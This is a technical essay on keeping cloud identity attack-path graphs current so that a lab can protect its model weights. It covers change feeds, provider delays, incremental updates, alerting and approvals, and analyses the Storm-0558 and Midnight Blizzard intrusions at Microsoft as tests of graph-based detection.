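An event-driven update starts from a record of one change. On AWS, that record usually comes from CloudTrail, which logs actions in an account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, its log files don't list events in order. If someone removes a permission and then restores it, a program that processes the two events in reverse will delete an edge that should remain. It is safer for the program to reread the current setting after each event. The program should also keep the event, because someone may have granted and withdrawn a permission before the program reread the setting.

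Some change notifications never arrive. A Google Cloud customer can create a feed that sends a message about each change, with the old and new settings. Google Cloud's *Monitor asset changes with Pub/Sub* explains that the feed stops working once someone permanently deletes the project that contains it. Google Cloud also drops any update that exceeds the message size limit. For users and groups in Entra ID, a program has to subscribe to notifications and renew the subscription at least every 29 days. Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* describes separate warnings for subscribers who risk missing changes. The lab should treat such a warning as a reason to rebuild the whole graph.

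The third method works for settings that engineers write as code. A tool such as Terraform compares the code with the existing settings and lists the changes it will make. A program can apply that list to a copy of the data behind the latest graph, redraw the edges and repeat the search. If someone new could reach the weights, the program holds the change for review. The program should test the policy that the tool will send to the cloud, because it can differ from the source files. The UK's Government Digital Service, for example, lost a subject condition between its source files and AWS. A solver like Zelkova can check whether a new policy allows any request that the old one refused.

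This check misses anything an engineer changes directly in the provider's console. It can also approve two changes that are safe separately but open an attack path together. For example, one change might add a contractor to a group while the other lets that group start training jobs. If the program tests both against the same graph, it will approve both. Testing changes one at a time, immediately before each takes effect, prevents this.

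Moving a resource, such as a project, may change the permissions it inherits, and Google Cloud can analyze the effects of a move in advance. Google's developer documentation calls this analysis best effort because it depends on which policies the caller can read, and those policies may change before the move.

These methods work best together. Azure Resource Graph receives a notification of each change and also runs regular full scans to catch any changes it missed. The example lab could respond to events that affect the bucket, the key and the six principals with direct access, rebuild the whole graph every six hours, and check infrastructure code before deployment.

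### Updating only the affected edges

An event-driven program has to work out which edges a change can alter:

| Change | Edges to recalculate |
|---|---|
| New member of an Entra ID group | One, from the member to the group |
| New member of an AWS group | Every permission edge from that user, because the group's policies can grant or deny access |
| New principal in a role's trust policy | Edges into that role; if the policy names a whole account, from every principal there |
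| New service control policy | Every permission edge from principals in the accounts it covers |
| New resource control policy | Every permission edge into resources in those accounts |

SpecterOps' published run averaged about 21,000 edges per account, so changing a policy that covers one account can mean a lot of work, and changing one that covers the whole organization means rebuilding nearly the entire graph. The program has to retest permissions it previously ruled out as well as existing edges, because deleting a denial can create edges that the graph has never contained. Withdrawing a grant doesn't always remove an edge, because another policy may grant the same permission.

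The program then updates W, the set of nodes with a path to the weights. A new edge from *u* to *v* changes W only if *v* is in W and *u* isn't. In that case, the program adds *u* and every node that can reach *u*.

Removing an edge is harder, because the program has to find out who still has another route. Suppose two help-desk workers, Ana and Ben, can reset each other's passwords, and Ana can also reset a storage administrator's. If the lab takes away Ana's power over the administrator, Ana still has an edge to Ben and Ben has one to Ana. A program that keeps everyone with an edge to another member of W will keep them both, although neither can reach the weights any longer. A correct program does this instead:

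1. Set aside *u* and every node that could reach *u*, since only these can lose their path.
2. Keep the rest of W.
3. Search backwards from the weights and the nodes it kept, and restore any node that the search finds.

In the worst case, updating the backward search after a change takes as long as a full search. This is rarely a problem because building the edges takes most of the processing time, so the lab can recalculate only the affected edges and still repeat the whole backward search after every change.

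### Documented delays at the three providers

A newly built graph can still contain old data if the provider is slow to record changes. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives the delay for CloudTrail logs. Google Cloud's *Asset types* lists several delays for its asset inventory, and Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* covers the company's own path-finding service.

| Data | Documented delay |
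|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed |
| AWS Access Analyzer, access from outside | Up to 30 minutes after most policy changes; up to 24 hours after a change to a resource control policy |
| AWS Access Analyzer, access from inside | Up to a day, because it scans daily |
| Azure change records | Less than 5 minutes |
| Entra ID notifications about users and groups | "Unknown", according to Microsoft |
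| Google Cloud inventory, most resources | Minutes |
| Google Cloud inventory, access policies | About 36 hours |
| Google Cloud inventory, Vertex AI | Up to 7 hours, or longer if an update fails |
| Google Cloud attack path simulations | About 6 hours, at most a day |

The 36-hour delay matters most, because access policies supply many of the edges. A graph rebuilt daily from that inventory could be 60 hours behind just before its next run. A collector can instead read each resource's policy directly, though this takes more requests. Google Cloud describes its change feed as real-time and lets customers use it to monitor access policies, which is hard to reconcile with a 36-hour delay. A customer can measure the feed's actual delay by changing a harmless permission and timing how long the change message takes to arrive.

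Azure records changes quickly, including the old and new values and who made the change. But Microsoft's examples cover things like machine sizes and tags, so an engineer should check that a new role assignment also produces a record. Azure keeps only 14 days of changes, so if the lab's program stops for longer than that, it must rebuild the whole graph to catch up.

Attack paths can also stay listed after they have been closed. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which finds attack paths in Azure, can take up to 24 hours to remove a resolved path from its list, according to Microsoft. Appel reports that a related Microsoft service takes in data from the company's own products within 72 hours. If an engineer removes a permission and the path still appears the next morning, the fix may still have worked.

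Google Cloud's simulations have a more basic limit for this purpose. They always start from the public internet, so they wouldn't find a path that begins with a stolen employee account.

### Permissions that exist between snapshots

If a permission exists for *d* hours and the lab takes a snapshot every *T* hours, the chance that at least one snapshot shows it is *d*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. A risky permission that lasts six hours has a 25% chance of appearing in a daily snapshot and would always appear if the lab took snapshots every six hours. A permission that lasts 15 minutes has about a 1% chance with daily snapshots and 25% with hourly ones.

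This assumes that the permission starts at a random time. A nightly snapshot misses access that engineers open only during the day, and an intruder who knows the schedule can work around it, so the lab should vary the time. (Eligible administrators are a separate case, since a collector can read their assignments even when their roles are inactive.)

A permission that comes and goes repeatedly is easier to catch. If it appears for six hours on ten separate days, at random times, the chance that at least one daily snapshot shows it is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%. The lab will notice the pattern only if it keeps its old graphs.

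### Recurring permission states in an Azure tenant

Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, searched for such patterns in about 100 snapshots of one large Azure tenant, covering roughly a year and about 31,000 software identities.

Parisel treated each combination of Azure roles, and the level at which an identity held them, as a state, and recorded every move between states. If identities can move from Reader to Contributor to Owner and back to Reader, those states form a circuit. Parisel argues that an identity in this circuit should have the risk score of an Owner, even while it is only a Reader. Parisel calls a circuit a "ratchet" if at least one step has no direct reverse, and considers ratchets the most dangerous kind.

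Parisel varied the length of the observation period for a group of about 1,200 identities and found that 132 repeatedly showed ratchets, not counting eight borderline cases. The most persistent appeared at 18 of the 21 lengths tested. Parisel also tested whether a short observation could show which identities had stable ratchets. The method produced six false alarms with 15 snapshots and none with 18 or 21. With 21 snapshots, it still missed about 19% of the stable ratchets in this group.

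These results are weaker than they look because the short observations came from the same data that determined the right answers. Parisel acknowledges that performance on new data could be worse. The observation periods also overlap and all end at the same snapshot, although Parisel calls them independent.

A ratchet also doesn't have to involve a gain in privilege. In a second group, five identities share a pattern that the paper encodes as 1/30. Under the paper's coding rules, this is a loop in which no step changes the privilege score. The paper counts 15 stable ratchets in this group, but these appear to be the same five identities counted under three settings.

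Parisel studied only one tenant, didn't model just-in-time elevation and didn't test whether ratchets lead to security incidents. The snapshots were also more than three and a half days apart on average, so a permission that lasted six hours had only about a 7% chance of appearing in one.

The example lab could record the highest access that each service role has had in the past 90 days and investigate any role that keeps regaining a path to the weights. An automatic deployment tool might be restoring a permission every time someone removes it. If so, the lab has to change the tool's settings.

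### Comparing graphs and raising alerts

After each update, a program can list everyone in the new W who wasn't in the old one. It should compare names instead of totals, because if one researcher leaves and a contractor gains a path, the count is still 70. Parisel describes a similar problem, in which identities swap permission sets but the sets themselves don't change, so a log of changes to the sets records nothing.

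Some dangerous changes don't add anyone to W. For example, W stays the same when a researcher who can already reach a checkpoint through a training job gains direct permission to read and decrypt it. The lab should also check for changes in the list of principals with direct access and the list of people who can get a checkpoint without approval. A useful alert includes the person's name, the whole path with the new edge marked, and the name of whoever created that edge.

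Several harmless events can look like changes in access:

- **A failed collection.** If the collector can't read an account, its paths disappear and the lab seems safer. The program should keep the account's old edges, mark them as out of date and report no path as closed until it has read the account again.
- **A new version of the collector.** It may draw edges that the old version missed. Running both versions on the same saved data separates these from real changes.
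- **A renamed identity.** The program should match identities by permanent identifier, or a rename will look like one person leaving and another arriving.

Some commercial services can send similar alerts. Microsoft says that since May 2024, Defender for Cloud has been able to email customers when it detects an attack path at or above a chosen risk level. It also logs each path with an identifier, so customers can compare lists of paths over time. Google Cloud's simulations exclude muted findings, so the lab would need to monitor who mutes them.

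### Testing with a planted path

If no alerts arrive for a month, either nobody has opened a new path or the system has stopped working. The lab can find out which by planting a harmless path. It creates a test bucket that contains a meaningless file, marks it as a target, and sets up a test account with no other access. At an unannounced time, an engineer gives the account permission to edit a test function whose role can read the bucket. The security team should get an alert naming the account and the function. When the engineer removes the permission, the program should report that the path has closed. The time between each change and its report is the real delay of the whole system.

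The planted path should have several hops so that the test covers more than direct permissions. Other planted paths can start in GitHub or Entra ID and end in AWS, because links between platforms are easy to lose. The lab can also leave a small permanent path in every account. If one of these disappears from the graph, the collector has probably failed to read that account. A planted path tests only the services it passes through, so detecting a path through a function doesn't show that the program would detect one through a training job.

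### Who approves a change that opens a path

The team that owns a role usually approves changes to it, but that team may not know that the role leads to the weights. When a change would open a new path, the lab should also require approval from whoever is responsible for the weights. Neither the person requesting the change nor anyone who would gain access from it should be able to approve it. The approver needs to see the whole path, but the program can show other engineers only a notice that the change needs review, since a description of the path would also help an intruder.

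Requiring this for every new person would slow down ordinary work. Hiring a 41st researcher adds someone to a route the lab has already accepted, so the head of research could approve the addition, up to an agreed limit of perhaps 45 researchers. Giving another service role permission to decrypt checkpoints creates a new route, so the person responsible for the weights should decide whether to approve it. Each approval should have a reason and an end date, after which the program treats the path as new again.

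Urgent repairs need a faster procedure. Two engineers on duty could approve a change that expires after 24 hours unless the person responsible for the weights confirms it. A thief could copy a checkpoint in far less time, so the alert should go out immediately, even for an approved change.

The approval system belongs in the graph too. Anyone who can edit the check, change the list of approvers or deploy code without passing the check can open a path alone. The identity that applies infrastructure code can also do this if it can change policies in the account that holds the weights. At the example lab, platform administrators apply this code themselves and only they can change the check, so the approval system adds nobody to the count.

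## Testing the graph against two intrusions at Microsoft

A planted path shows whether the lab's graph can find a route that an engineer already had in mind. Real intrusions are a harder test because the intruders chose the route, and two at Microsoft are unusually well documented. In 2023 Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft links to China, forged login tokens with a stolen signing key and read US officials' email. A few months later Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into a test account and then read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders. Both groups got the email by defeating the kind of identity system that also protects model weights.

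An engineer can ask four questions about each step of an intrusion:

1. Was there an edge, meaning that control of one thing gave control of the next?
2. Could a collector have obtained the data needed to draw it?
3. Could a customer have collected that data, or only Microsoft?
4. Did the tools of the time model that kind of edge?

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. As with GitHub's signing keys, anyone who held it could create tokens in other people's names. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft meant to retire this key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them that year after a major cloud outage linked to the process. It had no automatic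 alert for old keys that still worked.

A consumer key shouldn't have given access to work accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that in 2018 the company began publishing the keys for checking consumer and work tokens in one shared list. Each service then had to check that the right kind of key had signed a token. When Microsoft's mail developers adopted the list in 2022, they assumed that a code library made this check, but it didn't. Work mailboxes then accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so Storm-0558 could use it to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online.

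The group used this power selectively. The Board counts 22 compromised organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States, but gives no total for work mailboxes. Microsoft had first reported about 25 organizations. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which found 13 compromised accounts.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023 and told Microsoft, which at first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens. Microsoft realized on June 26 that the tokens were forged. According to the Board's timeline, the key stopped working on June 24, before Microsoft discovered the forgery, but Microsoft says it blocked the key for Outlook's web service on June 27 and for all affected consumer customers on July 3.

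When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had still not established how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had said the most probable explanation was that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a file recording what was in the program's memory. In this account, staff then moved the dump to a debugging system that Storm-0558 could reach through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft.

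In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still hypothesized more broadly that a mistake let the key leave the signing system and that the group then found the key through the engineer's account. The Board reports that Microsoft recognized the error soon after publishing the explanation but corrected it only after repeated questions.

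Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, and the group captured and reused a login token. No direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key.

The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Automatic key replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, and a correct check on the type of key would have kept the group out of work accounts. The Board also recommended recording every token when the provider issues it, so that a service can reject any token the provider never issued. At least one major cloud provider already used each technical measure the Board recommended.

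### Midnight Blizzard and the test application

Midnight Blizzard's intrusion began in late November 2023. Microsoft detected it on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes these steps:

1. The group tried common passwords on a few accounts and got into one in an old test tenant. The account had no second factor.
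2. It used this access to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created more applications, and a new corporate user to approve them.
4. It used the test application to give the new applications access to mailboxes.
5. It used the new applications to target corporate email accounts.

The second step worked because an Entra ID application can belong to one tenant and have a service principal in another. Anyone who can add a credential to the application in its home tenant can act as that service principal in the other tenant.

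Microsoft didn't say which permissions the test application held. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, infers them from the fourth step. An application can grant that kind of mailbox access only if it holds one of a few powerful roles or permissions, any of which is enough to take over the whole tenant. He concludes that the group had complete control of Microsoft's corporate tenant, which goes further than Microsoft's reports. He also assumes that the group took over the test application by adding a credential to it, though Microsoft didn't explain how the test account could do this.

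In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said the group had accessed a "very small percentage" of corporate email accounts, but gave no number. The accounts included those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft had no evidence at that time that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

Microsoft (2024) updated that account on March 8, reporting that the group had used information from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. The email also contained secrets, such as credentials, that customers had shared with Microsoft. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems. The update doesn't mention AI systems.

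### The four questions applied to each step

In the table, "tenant owner" means any organization could collect the same data about its own tenants. Microsoft was both the provider and the tenant owner in the second intrusion.

| Step | Was there an edge? | Was the data collectable? | By whom? | Did tools model it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storm-0558** | | | | |
| Laptop to engineer's account | Yes | Yes, from login records | Only Microsoft | Yes, for machines in Active Directory |
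| Engineer's account to signing key | Unknown | The account's permissions, but not an undetected copy of the key | Only Microsoft | No |
| Key to consumer mailboxes | Yes | Yes, from key records | Only Microsoft | No |
| Key to work mailboxes | Yes, from 2022 | Only by examining or testing the mail service | Only Microsoft | No |
| **Midnight Blizzard** | | | | |
| Internet to test account | Yes, because the password was guessable | The missing second factor, but not the weak password | Tenant owner | No |
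| Test account to test application | Yes | Yes | Tenant owner | Yes |
| Test application to its corporate service principal | Yes | Yes, with data from both tenants | Owner of both tenants | Partly, by marking the service principal as foreign |
| Service principal to corporate tenant | Very likely | Yes | Tenant owner | Yes |
| Corporate tenant to mailboxes | Yes | Yes | Tenant owner | Only as far as control of the tenant |
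| Stolen email to code and internal systems | Yes | Only by searching email for secrets | Tenant owner | No |

Attack path graphs can represent the decisive step in Midnight Blizzard's route but not the one in Storm-0558's. No victim of Storm-0558 could have collected any of the edges in its route, and the last edge came from a missing check in Microsoft's code, which no list of permissions would show. Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, couldn't reproduce the forged token during its investigation because it didn't have the key. Midnight Blizzard's decisive edge was a permission stored in the corporate tenant's own settings, and Microsoft said that attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products.

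The other steps fit the contrast less well. Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion started with an ordinary edge from a machine to its user. Microsoft could also have built an internal graph with a node for each signing key and an edge to every account it served. That graph would have shown that a key from 2016 could still sign tokens for every consumer account in 2023. To find the route to work accounts, though, someone would have had to test them with a token signed with a consumer key.

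A normal graph would have omitted two of Midnight Blizzard's steps. The first, guessing a password, matters less because a backward search from the corporate tenant can find the test application however an intruder reaches it. The last step is a more serious omission because it led from email to source code. An AI developer whose staff email each other storage credentials could lose its weights the same way.

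The most direct evidence about the tools comes from Hinck (2024). *Microsoft Breach* shows that BloodHound, with full data from AzureHound, can list service principals that belong to another tenant but control the tenant being examined. BloodHound's paid edition automatically reported two kinds of path that match the one Midnight Blizzard probably used. But Hinck works for SpecterOps and wrote the article roughly two months after the intrusion began, using an example tenant. The article shows that BloodHound could represent the path, but not that it had warned anyone about it.

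### Whether anyone would have picked out the path beforehand

The test is whether an analyst would have picked out the attack path beforehand, since anyone can draw an intrusion as a graph once they know the route. An analyst couldn't have found Storm-0558's route in a customer's graph, because the graph couldn't contain it. Whether an analyst looking at the graph in October 2023 would have picked Midnight Blizzard's path from among thousands depends on how they ranked the paths.

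Choke-point ranking would probably have put the test application low on the list. If 30 accounts in the test tenant could control it, its edge to the corporate tenant would score about 30, far below a permission that thousands of employees could use.

Ranking by the importance of the target would have worked better, but every other route to control of the tenant would have ranked equally high. BloodHound also automatically tags everything with full control of a tenant as a critical asset. If the test application already held a top-level role, an analyst might have taken it for a legitimate asset to protect. The two automatic reports that Hinck names would not have included it, because they cover only principals outside the tagged group. Hinck therefore tells users to check that group for foreign principals first.

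A search for outside applications that control the tenant would have narrowed the list most. SpecterOps generally recommends that no foreign principal have such control, so in many companies the search should return few results. Robbins notes that vendors such as Okta and Quest have legitimate applications with these powers, so some companies will still get results. The search may have returned many at Microsoft, which later removed about 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*.

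Finding the application without a graph tool would have been slow. The Azure portal showed neither the name of the dangerous permission nor the tenant that owned the application, so Robbins had to read the data behind the web page. He calls such paths "difficult, but not impossible to find" with free tools.

Because of the hindsight objection, we can't claim that a graph would have stopped Midnight Blizzard. SpecterOps published its searches after Microsoft had described the route, and nobody has published a ranking of Microsoft's paths from before the intrusion. But the search for outside applications doesn't depend on details of this case. A security team could have run it routinely, and if Robbins is right about the test application's permissions, the search would very likely have listed it.

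The example lab can test its ranking of paths without hindsight. It can save a graph before a practice intrusion, then give that graph afterward to an analyst who knows nothing about the exercise and ask which 20 paths to close first. If the route used in the exercise isn't among them, the lab should change how it ranks paths.

### Changes at Microsoft and in the tools

Microsoft has changed how it protects signing keys. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes the first results of a security program that the company announced in November 2023. Dedicated hardware now generates, stores and automatically replaces the keys for consumer and work accounts. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, and by that November it had done the same with about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens.

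Microsoft has also made token checks more consistent. It reported that one standard library validated 90% of Entra ID tokens for its own applications by April 2025, up from about 73% in the first report. A standard library helps only if services use it and it makes the right checks. The actor-token flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2025, was another failure to check where a token came from.

Microsoft had removed 6.3 million old tenants by April 2025. Midnight Blizzard used a leftover tenant of this kind, but an inactive tenant is dangerous mainly when something in it has permissions outside it, so the total doesn't show how many attack paths Microsoft closed.

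In 2025 SpecterOps introduced Privilege Zones, which make it easier for BloodHound users to mark important systems and identities other than the top administrators as targets. A developer could create a zone for its checkpoint storage. An engineer can also use OpenGraph to add a signing key as a node by hand. But a customer's collector still can't read a cloud provider's key records or discover a missing check in that provider's code.

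Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that attackers use frontier AI models to find vulnerabilities and chain attack paths faster than they could by hand. If so, a lab has less reason to leave a path open just because it looks hard to find.

### What the two cases mean for a developer's weights

The example lab can't remove the edges from Microsoft's or GitHub's signing keys to its own accounts, but it can limit what an intruder can do with a forged login. AWS told the Board that its customers sign each request with a narrowly limited key, so an intruder who captures a request can repeat only the same action. This design doesn't stop someone who uses a forged Entra ID or GitHub login to get AWS credentials, because they can sign new requests.

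The State Department's method of detection is worth copying. The department had paid extra for a log of every access to a mailbox, which it used to learn which applications normally read its mail. An alert then flagged unusual access. Such an alert can catch a forged token, which carries a real user's name and so passes a rule that checks only names. Only six principals have direct access to the lab's checkpoints, so the lab can record the programs and networks each one normally uses and how much data it normally reads, then alert on anything else.

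The lab has to turn on logs of individual file reads before an intrusion. The Commerce Department didn't have the premium log in 2023, and Microsoft couldn't later supply records of earlier access. Microsoft has since made such logs available to more customers. The Board wants every cloud provider to include them at no extra charge, keep them for at least six months and record the provider's own access. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. But a thief could copy a checkpoint in minutes, so even a good alert may come too late to protect weights.

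Microsoft's crash-dump theory is a reason to add crash dumps to the inventory of copies. Microsoft never found a dump with the key in it, but it admitted that its rules had once allowed staff to move dumps out of the signing system. An inference server holds weights in memory, so its dumps may contain them. The lab should either stop these servers from saving full dumps or protect the dumps as it protects checkpoints. If it runs its own login server, it should also add that server's signing key to the graph, replace the key automatically and test that other services reject tokens signed with the wrong key.

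Midnight Blizzard's route gives the lab a more specific search to run. Suppose the lab once built an application in a test tenant and let it manage group membership in the main one. The path would be:

test account → test application → administrators group → AWS administrator role → evaluation role → checkpoint

A collector that reads only the main tenant would find the application's service principal but not the people who can control it, so the lab's count of 70 would be too low. The lab should collect from every tenant it owns, including those it thinks nobody uses. It can close this path by removing the application's permission in the main tenant, even if nobody remembers who runs the test tenant.

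The lab should also search its email and chat for credentials. For each one that still works, the graph should have an edge from everyone who can read the message to whatever the credential opens. That edge should stay until the lab replaces the credential, even if the message is deleted, because an intruder may already have copied it.
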